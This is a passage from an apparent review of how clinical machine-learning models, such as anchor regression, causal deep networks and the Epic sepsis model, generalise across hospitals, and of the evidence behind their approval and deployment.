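The index *e* runs over the training databases and *i* over the observations in each one. Xᵢ holds the inputs, yᵢ is the outcome, and yᵢ − Xᵢβ is the model's error. The first term is the usual sum of squared errors. The second adds up the errors in each database before squaring, so errors in opposite directions cancel. It is large only when the model's predictions for a database are too high or too low on average. Dividing by nₑ, the number of observations in the database, makes it equal to nₑ times the square of the average error.

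γ sets the strength of the penalty. At γ = 1 there is no penalty, and the method is ordinary least squares. Increasing γ pushes the average error in each database toward zero, even if the errors for individual patients get larger.

The "anchor" is the variable that marks the differences a developer wants to guard against, here the database. It can also be continuous, such as the year of admission, in which case the penalty applies to the part of the error that a linear model could predict from the year.

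Vasopressors are drugs that should raise blood pressure at every hospital. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so the link between the dose and a patient's condition also depends on each hospital's prescribing policy, as with donepezil.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals A and B have similar patients, but A prescribes an average of 1 unit of the drug and B prescribes 3. Each unit raises blood pressure by 5 points, so the average pressure is 65 at A and 75 at B. Within each hospital, though, average pressure is 1 point lower for each extra unit, because patients on higher doses were sicker to begin with. A model has to predict pressure from the dose alone.

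If the variance of the dose within each hospital is 2, ordinary least squares gives an estimate between these two patterns, with pressure rising by 1 point per unit of dose. Its average prediction is 69 at A, which is 4 too high, and 71 at B, which is 4 too low. The penalty acts on these average errors, and with γ = 4 the slope rises to 3 and both errors shrink to 2.

The table adds two new hospitals with similar patients, C with an average dose of 2 and D with an average dose of 5. Every average squared error includes an assumed 76 from variation unrelated to the slope.

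| γ | Slope | Error at A and B | Error at C | Error at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 1 | 100 | 84 | 228 |
| 4 | 3 | 112 | 108 | 144 |
| 10 | 4 | 127 | 126 | 135 |
| Very large | 5 | 148 | 148 | 148 |

The penalty makes predictions worse at the training hospitals and at C, which has similar prescribing habits, but far better at D. With a very large γ, the slope equals the drug's true effect and the error is the same at every hospital. Even at D, predictions are slightly better with γ = 10 than with a very large γ, because a high dose is still a useful sign that a patient is very ill.

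For linear models, the method provably minimises the worst-case error over hospitals that differ from one another in the same ways as the training hospitals, but more strongly. A larger γ allows for larger differences. The proof also assumes that outcomes are equally hard to predict everywhere, which was not true of the nine databases. Prediction errors varied far more between databases than with γ.

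### What the penalty achieved in intensive care

Londschien and colleagues used the penalty in linear models and in boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They did not test deep networks. The theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to the boosted version, which they call anchor boosting. But trees give constant predictions outside the range of their training data, so they can't produce the extreme values that a linear model might.

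The models predicted blood levels of lactate four hours ahead and creatinine 24 hours ahead. They also predicted two emergencies, circulatory failure and acute kidney injury. The researchers used six databases for training, and when they tested on one of these, they trained on the other five. They used three more databases only for testing because they expected these to differ the most. The three came from a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital.

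For creatinine, the penalty reduced the boosted trees' mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. The linear models' error fell by about 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. For kidney injury, the boosted trees' score for detecting rare events improved by about 4% at the children's hospital and about 1% on some of the others. Several databases showed no clear benefit. These gains also depend on a suitable γ, which a hospital would have to choose without seeing the test results.

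A percentage makes it hard to tell whether a gain matters, so Londschien and colleagues expressed the gain as a number of patients. They drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from the target database, trained an ordinary model on each, and found how many patients it took to match the outside model. The penalty roughly doubled that number in the best cases, which were boosted trees on an older Boston database and linear models on three other databases.

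The children's hospital had the largest percentage gain, but that gain looks less impressive on this scale because data from fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved model. A hospital that differs this much from the training data could benefit more from collecting a small sample of its own than from any choice of penalty.

Londschien and colleagues also cite an alternative that needs no causal theory, a large general-purpose model that Burger and colleagues trained on intensive care data. They found that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. If that rule applies here, the penalty at its best helps about as much as quadrupling the outside data. That is a good result for a change to the training formula, though it appeared only for some databases.

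Choosing γ is difficult. The researchers tried leaving out one training database at a time and picking the γ that gave the best predictions, on average, for the omitted database. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which suited the six similar databases but was too small for the three unusual ones. Choosing γ by the worst result instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the worst result may come from a database where outcomes are simply harder to predict.

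Knowing the likely size of the shift is not a reliable way to choose γ either, because in the linear models the best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty that keeps coefficients small. Making that penalty ten times stronger reduced the best γ about tenfold, and the researchers know of no explanation.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors, including diagnosis codes, which staff usually assign at the end of a stay. This breaks an assumption of the theory, because the codes can depend on what happened to the patient. The penalty still helped, which they see as a sign that the method tolerates such violations. The result also weakens the causal interpretation, because if the penalty works when its assumptions are false, its success elsewhere is only weak evidence that they are true.

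### Three regimes of local data

Londschien and colleagues describe three regimes, which depend on how many local patients with known outcomes a hospital has. With very few, it should use the outside model unchanged, because refitting would mostly add noise. With more, it should refit the outside model to its own patients. With a large number, it should ignore the outside data and train its own model.

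For linear models, their refitting method minimises the error on local patients plus a penalty for moving the coefficients away from the outside model's. For boosted trees, it keeps each tree's splits, such as whether lactate is above a certain level, and updates only the values at the ends of the branches, blending the old values with those that best fit the local patients. Changing the splits as well would require more data.

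The boundaries between the regimes vary with the task and the hospital. For five of the six training databases, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. Some of the higher figures are extrapolated beyond the number of patients in the database. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, the outside data were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients.

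Tranchellini and colleagues likewise found that the best strategy for their sepsis networks depended on the amount of local data, although outside records still improved AUROC at their largest hospitals. Neither result depends on causal theory. With an intermediate amount of local data, a hospital can refit a model trained with or without the anchor penalty, and Londschien and colleagues used the local data to choose between the two.

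### Whether causes transfer better than other inputs

Other methods for domain generalisation have done less well in intensive care. A 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, cited by Londschien and colleagues, used data from several institutions and found that many such methods gave little benefit over simple baselines. The two studies are compatible, because Londschien and colleagues compared their models with and without the anchor penalty, not with those other methods.

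Nastl and Hardt (2024) challenge the causal approach more directly in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They compared models that use only causes of the outcome with models that use every available input, on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came from several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another.

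In all 16 tasks, the models with every input were more accurate than the causal models in both familiar and new domains. Nastl and Hardt also found that the causal models didn't have smaller drops in accuracy between the two. A supporter of causal prediction might have accepted lower accuracy in return for smaller drops. For example, a model that goes from 72% in the familiar domain to 71% in a new one is more predictable than one that goes from 80% to 75%, although it is less accurate in both. Nastl and Hardt concluded that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

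More sophisticated causal methods did not change the result. Methods designed to generalise did no better than standard models trained on the same causes. Algorithms that try to infer causes from the data either failed to run or chose inputs that did no better than the researchers' selection. Nastl and Hardt's findings also held when they tested the effect of having misclassified some inputs.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a method that learns simple rules from invariant relationships. The paper reports that, on real datasets with Nastl and Hardt's lists of causes, the method tended to keep adding causes as its models grew, while an ordinary version sometimes stopped finding them. But it accepts earlier evidence that using only causes reduces accuracy, and calls this a trade-off between understanding and predicting. A researcher looking for possible treatments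 might accept the lower accuracy, but a hospital that only wants accurate warnings has less reason to.

One reply to Nastl and Hardt is that several of their causal inputs were not stable. According to *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), these inputs had a different relationship with the outcome in the new domain, while some of the non-causal inputs were stable and so gave the full models additional reliable information. On this view, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in these datasets, but don't test what happens when those assumptions hold.

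That defends the theory but not its use in practice. Nastl and Hardt chose the causes from knowledge of each subject, as a hospital's developers would have to. If careful researchers can't tell in advance which inputs will be stable, the developers may not be able to either. They could check stability with data from several hospitals, but then they would be selecting inputs for stability, whether or not they were causes.

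Restricting a model to causes is also stricter than causal theory requires, because stable effects of a disease are safe to use. A pneumonia model that used vaccination and age but not blood oxygen would predict poorly even if it transferred perfectly. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore strong evidence against using causes alone, but much weaker evidence against a model like deep CAMA, which also uses effects.

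The benchmarks may also contain too little harmful shift. If a shortcut still mostly works in the new domain, a model that uses it will beat one that doesn't, just as ordinary least squares did best at hospital C in the blood pressure example. A fair test of causal methods needs some domains where the shortcut fails or reverses. This objection fits both the large percentage gains at the children's hospital and Kostin and colleagues' theory, in which causal knowledge helps most under large shifts.

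Such shifts occur in medicine, as they did with the COVID-19 X-ray networks, but a hospital choosing a model needs to know how common they are. If most new hospitals resemble the training ones, using all the inputs is good advice on average, though it will reduce accuracy at the rare hospital where a shortcut's correlation with the outcome reverses. Average benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to performance at that hospital, so developers who worry about such cases should also look at the worst result.

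### Deep networks on clinical records

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 report tests of causality-inspired deep networks on clinical records. The tests differ in what counts as a new environment.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents cDEEP, which predicts death, sepsis, acute kidney injury and three other outcomes within the next 24 hours. It alternates between training a network and inferring which inputs cause each outcome, and it keeps 17 to 27 of the 39 inputs. The data came from 187,427 patients in the MIMIC-IV and eICU databases.

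Cheng and colleagues trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones, then did a second test with patients admitted in later years. Both tests use real differences between patients, but because the study did not hold out a hospital, neither shows how the network would perform with another hospital's equipment or practices.

cDEEP matched or beat the other methods in most comparisons when it used only the inputs it had selected as causes. The other methods included invariant risk minimisation and dropout, the standard technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. A version of cDEEP fine-tuned on all 39 inputs did even better, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's finding. But the version with fewer inputs would be easier for a hospital to run.

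cDEEP also uses "cause" in a weaker sense than usual. An input counts as a cause if changing it changes the network's prediction and so helps to forecast the outcome. Creatinine counts as a cause of kidney injury by this definition, but it rises because the kidneys are failing, and doctors use it to diagnose the injury. Cheng and colleagues prove that a model using only the true causes has the best worst-case performance, but the proof assumes that the causal graph is correct.

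Zhang and Li, who train their network to hide which hospital a record came from, did test it on a hospital system not used in training. They describe records from four hospital systems, three for training and one for testing, and predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and sudden deterioration. On the fourth system, the AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for the same network with ordinary training. The average gap between predicted and observed risks was 0.039, compared with 0.055 for ordinary training.

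A simple classifier identified the hospital 72.1% of the time from the ordinary network's internal summaries, but only 39.7% of the time from the new network's, so the training worked as Zhang and Li intended. Removing either of the training's two penalties reduced the AUROC to between 0.831 and 0.834, which was still higher than with ordinary training. One of those penalties is a form of invariant risk minimisation, which had not helped in the study by Guo and colleagues.

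Zhang and Li don't name the hospital systems, say how many patients they had, or give confidence intervals. Other researchers therefore can't check these results, which would otherwise be some of the most encouraging for deep networks. With a single test hospital, the gain of 0.023 could be partly due to that hospital's particular patients.

DISCERN has the clearest test on real hospitals. Zhu and colleagues used the first 48 hours of intensive care records to predict death in hospital, training on eICU and testing on MIMIC-IV, then doing the reverse. The MIMIC-IV test covered 9,922 patients from one hospital, and the eICU test covered 22,982 patients from 57 hospitals. DISCERN did better in both directions than an ordinary network with the same design and inputs, though the study also included a stronger ordinary network.

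| Model | eICU → MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV → eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, same design | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| Ordinary training, best of two other designs | 0.808 | 0.792 |
| SWAD-style training, another design | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| DISCERN without its correction | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |

Comparing the network with and without the correction gives good evidence that the correction helped this network, since nearly everything else was the same. For a hospital choosing a model, the comparison with the strongest ordinary network is more relevant. DISCERN's gains over that network were only 0.010 and 0.020, and its scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.017. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and uses no causal model, did slightly better than DISCERN on MIMIC-IV.

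Zhu and colleagues had also looked at some of the test patients during earlier rounds of development. The two databases differ in how staff record and measure things, but the theory behind the correction assumes that only the selection of patients changes. So the correction may have helped for reasons that the theory doesn't cover.

The correction removes information that comes from who enters the dataset, which can reduce performance when the shift goes the other way. In their simulations, when the link between background factors and disease was even stronger in the test population than in the training data, the uncorrected model identified the disease state with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.880 for DISCERN. A hospital that doesn't know whether such a link will weaken or strengthen can't tell in advance whether the correction will help.

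An earlier version of DISCERN did worse than ordinary training on data from an Alzheimer's research project. Zhu and colleagues trained it on younger people and tested it on 217 of the oldest. It used brain scans, genetic data and other records to distinguish healthy people from those with mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease. It scored 0.711, while an ordinary network scored 0.738. Another variant scored 0.761, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate than the ordinary network's. Zhu and colleagues do not claim a clinical improvement from this test.

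## Observation of systems in clinical use

Researchers tested the causality-based methods on stored records, so nobody acted on the predictions. Hospitals use many other models in patient care, and outside investigators have studied a few of these closely.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it added a model to this software that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

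The model caught 843 cases, while an alarm that flagged 18% of patients at random would have caught about 460. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients the model caught, so a nurse would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

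This model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Simple models can therefore also perform poorly at a new hospital, and replacing a deep network with one may not prevent this.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side measured performance, rather than from the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

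A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system isolated the effect of timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

All three figures come from the same model and the same health system, so a change of hospital or equipment can't explain the fall. The investigators suspect that the model was picking up the doctors' own suspicions, because its inputs reflected tests and treatments that doctors order when they already have sepsis in mind:

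sepsis → doctor's suspicion → tests and antibiotics → model's score

Part of the fall was probably unavoidable, since patients are harder to tell apart before they become very ill, but an AUROC of 0.53 is close to guessing.

A more robust model would not have solved this problem. Suspicion could lead to antibiotics in the same way in every hospital in the country, and a model that relied on this pattern would then score 0.87 everywhere without giving doctors any new information. Drawing the graph might still have helped, because it prompts a developer to ask which inputs exist only after someone has suspected the disease.

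The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers' explanation is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. This is more plausible than an effect of prevalence alone, which shouldn't lower the AUROC. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of the three factors matters most.

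### A second version, fitted to each hospital

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses boosted trees and can be fitted to a hospital's own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fitted it locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

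| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, with 7 to 14% of its alerts correct. The new version was better at every site. Its performance also fell very little when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, so it depends less on clinicians' suspicions than the old version did.

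It's harder to say what produced the improvement, because Epic changed the algorithm and added local fitting in the same release, and no site ran the new version without the fitting. Even after fitting, the threshold that caught 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

The last row of the table is also important. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that window. The model could not have given a reliable warning for these patients. If they are counted as missed cases, the model's sensitivity in Michigan drops from 60% to 42%.

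Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, without showing anyone the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they applied to the same patients and scores. The definition alone could therefore account for a difference of 0.09 between two published studies.

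The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 by the Sepsis-3 definition, compared with 0.89 overall. The mix of patients may explain part of the difference between MetroHealth, where the median encounter lasted about five hours, and Michigan, where it lasted about 22 hours.

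Such variation is normal for sepsis models. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) combined 34 studies, most of which used stored data, and found an average AUROC of 0.913. They estimated that a comparable model in a new setting could score between 0.66 and 0.98.

By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan results appeared.

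### Approved models near home and far from it

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) looked at a much wider range of systems. They collected 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of models that regulators had approved or hospitals had put into use. Deep learning was the most common approach, and most of the models worked from scans or other diagnostic tests.

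| Where the study tested the model | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the city or country where it was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | < .001 |
| In another city or country | 74.1% | 76.3% | .45 |

The two rows of the table contain different models, so the nine-point drop in AI accuracy from the first row to the second does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is used in a new place. The models in the second row may have had harder tasks or been worse from the start. Clinicians did about equally well in both rows, which suggests that the cases were about equally hard for people, though not necessarily for software. The boundary between the rows is also unclear, since a model that moves between two cities in one country seems to fit both descriptions.

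The P value of .45 in the second row also does not show that AI and clinicians were equally good. Calculating back from it gives a plausible range for the AI of roughly 8 points worse than the clinicians to 3 or 4 points better. The uncertainty is even larger for lower-middle-income countries, where AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2% (P = .48). Chen and colleagues describe results of this kind as "performance parity", but the figures for lower-middle-income countries are compatible with the AI being 20 points behind.

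The AI's lead over clinicians differs by 7.8 points between the two rows, from 5.6 points ahead to 2.2 behind. Chen and colleagues give no P value for this difference, but a rough calculation from the two P values they do give puts it at about .02 or lower if the studies are independent. They may not be independent, because some evaluate the same models or datasets. The difference between the two groups of studies is still probably real, and the move to a new place is one possible reason for it.

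Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is also a poor measure for rare conditions. In the 2021 Michigan study, a model that never raised an alarm would have been 93% accurate, while Epic's was 80% accurate.

The review's literature search covered studies from 2000 to January 2024, so the review provides little evidence about recent systems. It also excluded 339 of 510 otherwise suitable studies because they lacked details about patients or performance. It doesn't include hospitals that never published their results.

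### Retinal photographs in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and a photograph of the back of the eye often reveals the damage in time to treat it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using a Google network to detect this damage in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). The software rejected photographs below a set quality, which excluded 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months.

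Many of the nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, which reduced the quality of the photographs. Patients whose images the software refused had to see a specialist on another day, which was a burden for people who would lose a day's pay or could not travel easily. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

The network rejected these photographs without grading them, so it didn't misread them. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, and a developer worried about changed inputs might well build in this safeguard, but it meant that the clinics had to make extra referrals. A causal model that represented lighting as a manipulation might have graded some of the images, but a darker room would have helped with all the dim ones.

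Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) reported much better results from southern India in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. They took a random sample of about 1% of the patients whom Google's system had screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023, and asked American ophthalmologists to grade the photographs. For severe disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. This is strong evidence that a deep network can stay accurate over several years of routine use, at many sites and on very many patients.

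The results from the two countries are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Thai study was mainly about nurses, patients and working conditions. The Indian accuracy figures cover only the 3,941 of 4,537 photographs that were good enough to grade, so they exclude the kind of image that caused problems in Thailand.

### Breast screening after a change of machine or software

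In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial breast screening product on three years of mammograms from one British region. They ran it on stored images, so it did not affect any woman's care, but they used it as a hospital would have received it. At the threshold set in advance, the product would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with about 5% recalled by the screening service.

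A threshold chosen from local data cut the product's recall rate to 13.0%. Recalls roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the product would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening service had found.

The network could evidently still rank the images well, and the problem was mostly the scale of its scores. Like the rescaling that Roschewitz and colleagues used, separate thresholds rely on the causal fact that a machine's software affects the image and not the cancer, but they don't need a causal network. They aren't always enough, as the Philips mammograms in Switzerland showed.

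A screening service that installed such a product without any monitoring would notice a tripled recall rate within days, because its clinics would fill up. It might take years to notice an upgrade that lowered the scores, because missed cancers are found only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

### A delirium model at a second hospital

Some systems lose little performance when they move into clinical use. Delirium is sudden confusion that is common in older hospital patients and that staff often miss. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed a model that estimates patients' risk of delirium from clinical notes and other data. In *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, the hospital's researchers reported that detection rose fourfold after the hospital began using the model, and that patients received lower daily doses of sedatives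 and antipsychotics.

The hospital group then ran the model at Mount Sinai Morningside, a separate hospital with older patients, without retraining it. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in *JAMA Network Open*. The AUROC was 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at the original hospital. Of the patients the model flagged, 25.9% had delirium at Morningside and 19.4% at the original hospital. The share of correct alerts may be higher at Morningside simply because its patients are older and get delirium more often.

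Staff at Morningside detected delirium in an average of 9.23% of patients a month before they began using the model, and 19.59% afterwards. Patients in the earlier period were older, with a median age of 78 compared with about 76 in the later period, so age can't explain the increase. Greater attention to delirium might explain some of it, since introducing a new system usually involves training and reminders. Yesil notes that the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

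Morningside is a fairly easy test of transfer because it is in the same city and hospital group as the original hospital, and its doctors may write notes in similar ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes another delirium model whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on outside intensive care records. The review also mentions delirium software that did well at an outside hospital, but only after retraining on local data.

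### When an alert changes the patient's record

A model in clinical use can alter the outcomes used to judge it, a problem that studies of stored records largely avoid. In a hypothetical ward, 100 patients will develop sepsis and the model flags 60 of them beforehand, so its true sensitivity is 60%.

Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 patients who will develop sepsis unless doctors intervene. If nobody sees the alerts, investigators will measure a sensitivity of 60%. If doctors respond and prevent sepsis in 20 of the flagged patients, the records will show only 80 cases, 40 of them flagged. The measured sensitivity falls to 50%, and the 20 patients who benefited most from the alerts count as false alarms.

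Alerts can also make the measured sensitivity too high. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Suppose alerts prevent no cases of sepsis, but they lead doctors to order both for 30 flagged patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The records then contain 130 cases, 90 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 69%.

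Wong and colleagues recognised the second danger. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, and noted that all four health systems had already used alerts from the old one. That is reassuring, but if alerts prevented some cases and added others to the records, the two effects could cancel out. Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids this problem but makes it impossible to learn how staff respond to alerts.

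Neither approach finds patients with sepsis whom nobody suspected of having it. Without a culture or antibiotics, they are never recorded as cases, so a model's measured performance does not drop when it misses the same patients the doctors missed.

Harm to patients is even harder to establish. Epic's first model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis in Michigan, but the hospital did not miss them, since doctors were treating patients on their own judgement. The model could have done harm if doctors were reassured by the absence of an alert, or if thousands of false alarms led nurses to ignore the correct ones. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes both risks and cites experiments in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience. The Michigan study measured how well the scores identified sepsis, not how staff reacted to them.

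Abdelqader and colleagues believe that many more tools fail because of bad implementation than because of weak models. An alert may arrive too late, interrupt someone who can't act on it, or identify a risk that nobody can reduce. This is an informed opinion, since they don't count such failures, but bad implementation fits what happened in the Thai clinics and with the first Epic model at least as well as distribution shift does.

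To find out whether a system helps or harms patients, a hospital needs a comparison group that differs only in whether staff see the alerts. It could switch the alerts on ward by ward in a random order and compare deaths, antibiotic use and length of stay between wards with alerts and wards still waiting for them. If the model also ran on the waiting wards without showing staff its scores, the hospital could measure its accuracy where nobody had acted on them.

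## Approvals, rules and local testing: whether fragility has held back deployment

Few AI systems go through a controlled comparison like that before hospitals can buy them. In the United States, a company usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI software as a medical device. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials linked to each AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial. Only three had been tested on an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

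The 34 trials also provide little information about how well the devices work for different patients and in different places. Only 9 reported results for separate groups, such as men and women, and 23 took place only in the United States. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but just 3 of the trials.

### Authorisation without trials

Most AI devices reach the American market by a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A company that shows this doesn't have to run a trial, and the older product may never have had one either. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next.

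Their figures show that the FDA authorises devices without public evidence of benefit to patients, but not that the devices are unsafe or useless. A network that finds bleeding on brain scans may be accurate and help patients even if nobody has measured whether it prevents deaths. Companies may also hold unpublished test results, and the search could have missed trials that the FDA's summaries don't mention. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the lack of trials may reflect device regulation in general.

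They propose that companies run trials with at least 2,000 patients after authorisation and measure outcomes such as death. For many devices, 2,000 patients would be too few. If 5% of patients die without the device, a trial of that size with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the device cut deaths to about 2.6%. Having the same chance of detecting a cut to 4% would take about 13,500 patients.

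Authorisations of AI-enabled medical devices have grown quickly. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counts 42 between 1995 and 2015, and 331 in 2025 alone. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA has authorised large numbers of devices despite doubts about robustness, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a lack of robustness hinders the use of networks in critical decisions. But the list omits products that companies abandoned because of failures at a second hospital, and it doesn't show how often anyone uses the authorised ones. It also leaves out some widely used models, such as Epic's first sepsis model, which reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA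 authorisation.

### What hospitals report as obstacles

Surveys show hospitals' decisions more directly. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied by the maker of their records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% reported checking accuracy on their own data and 44% reported checking for bias. So roughly a quarter of all the hospitals used models without reporting a local accuracy check.

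The survey covered simple models as well as deep networks, and what hospitals counted as a check could range from a careful study to a quick look at a few cases. Even so, it suggests that many hospitals adopt models without first checking that they work locally. Fragility hasn't done much to stop these hospitals from adopting models, though it may endanger their patients.

In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American health systems what was holding back their use of AI. Immature tools were a significant barrier for 77%, financial concerns for 47% and regulatory uncertainty for 40%. "Immature" might describe a model that fails on a new scanner, but it could equally describe one that is inaccurate everywhere or doesn't fit into the records software. Fragility may therefore be an important obstacle, but the survey doesn't show that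 it is. Even so, 90% of these health systems had at least partly deployed AI for medical imaging.

Some obstacles to deployment would remain even if a model worked equally well at every hospital. Hospitals would still have to pay for it, connect it to their records and find staff to respond to its alerts. Someone would also have to be accountable for its remaining errors. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions would bear the same responsibility as a doctor who signs them. The courts have not decided, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

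The obstacles to deployment overlap. A fragile model costs more because every hospital has to test it and perhaps adjust it, and a hospital's fear of lawsuits may come from a worry that the model will fail on its patients. A survey that lists "cost", "liability" and "immature tools" as separate answers will therefore understate the effect of fragility.

Fragility itself seems to have kept a few models from patients. The kidney ultrasound network described by Kwong and colleagues flagged every new patient until the team converted the image files, so clinicians could not have used it as it was. The COVID-19 X-ray networks also had serious shortcuts, but DeGrave gave other reasons why they were not used clinically, including that doctors already had a laboratory test.

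### The robustness duty in European law

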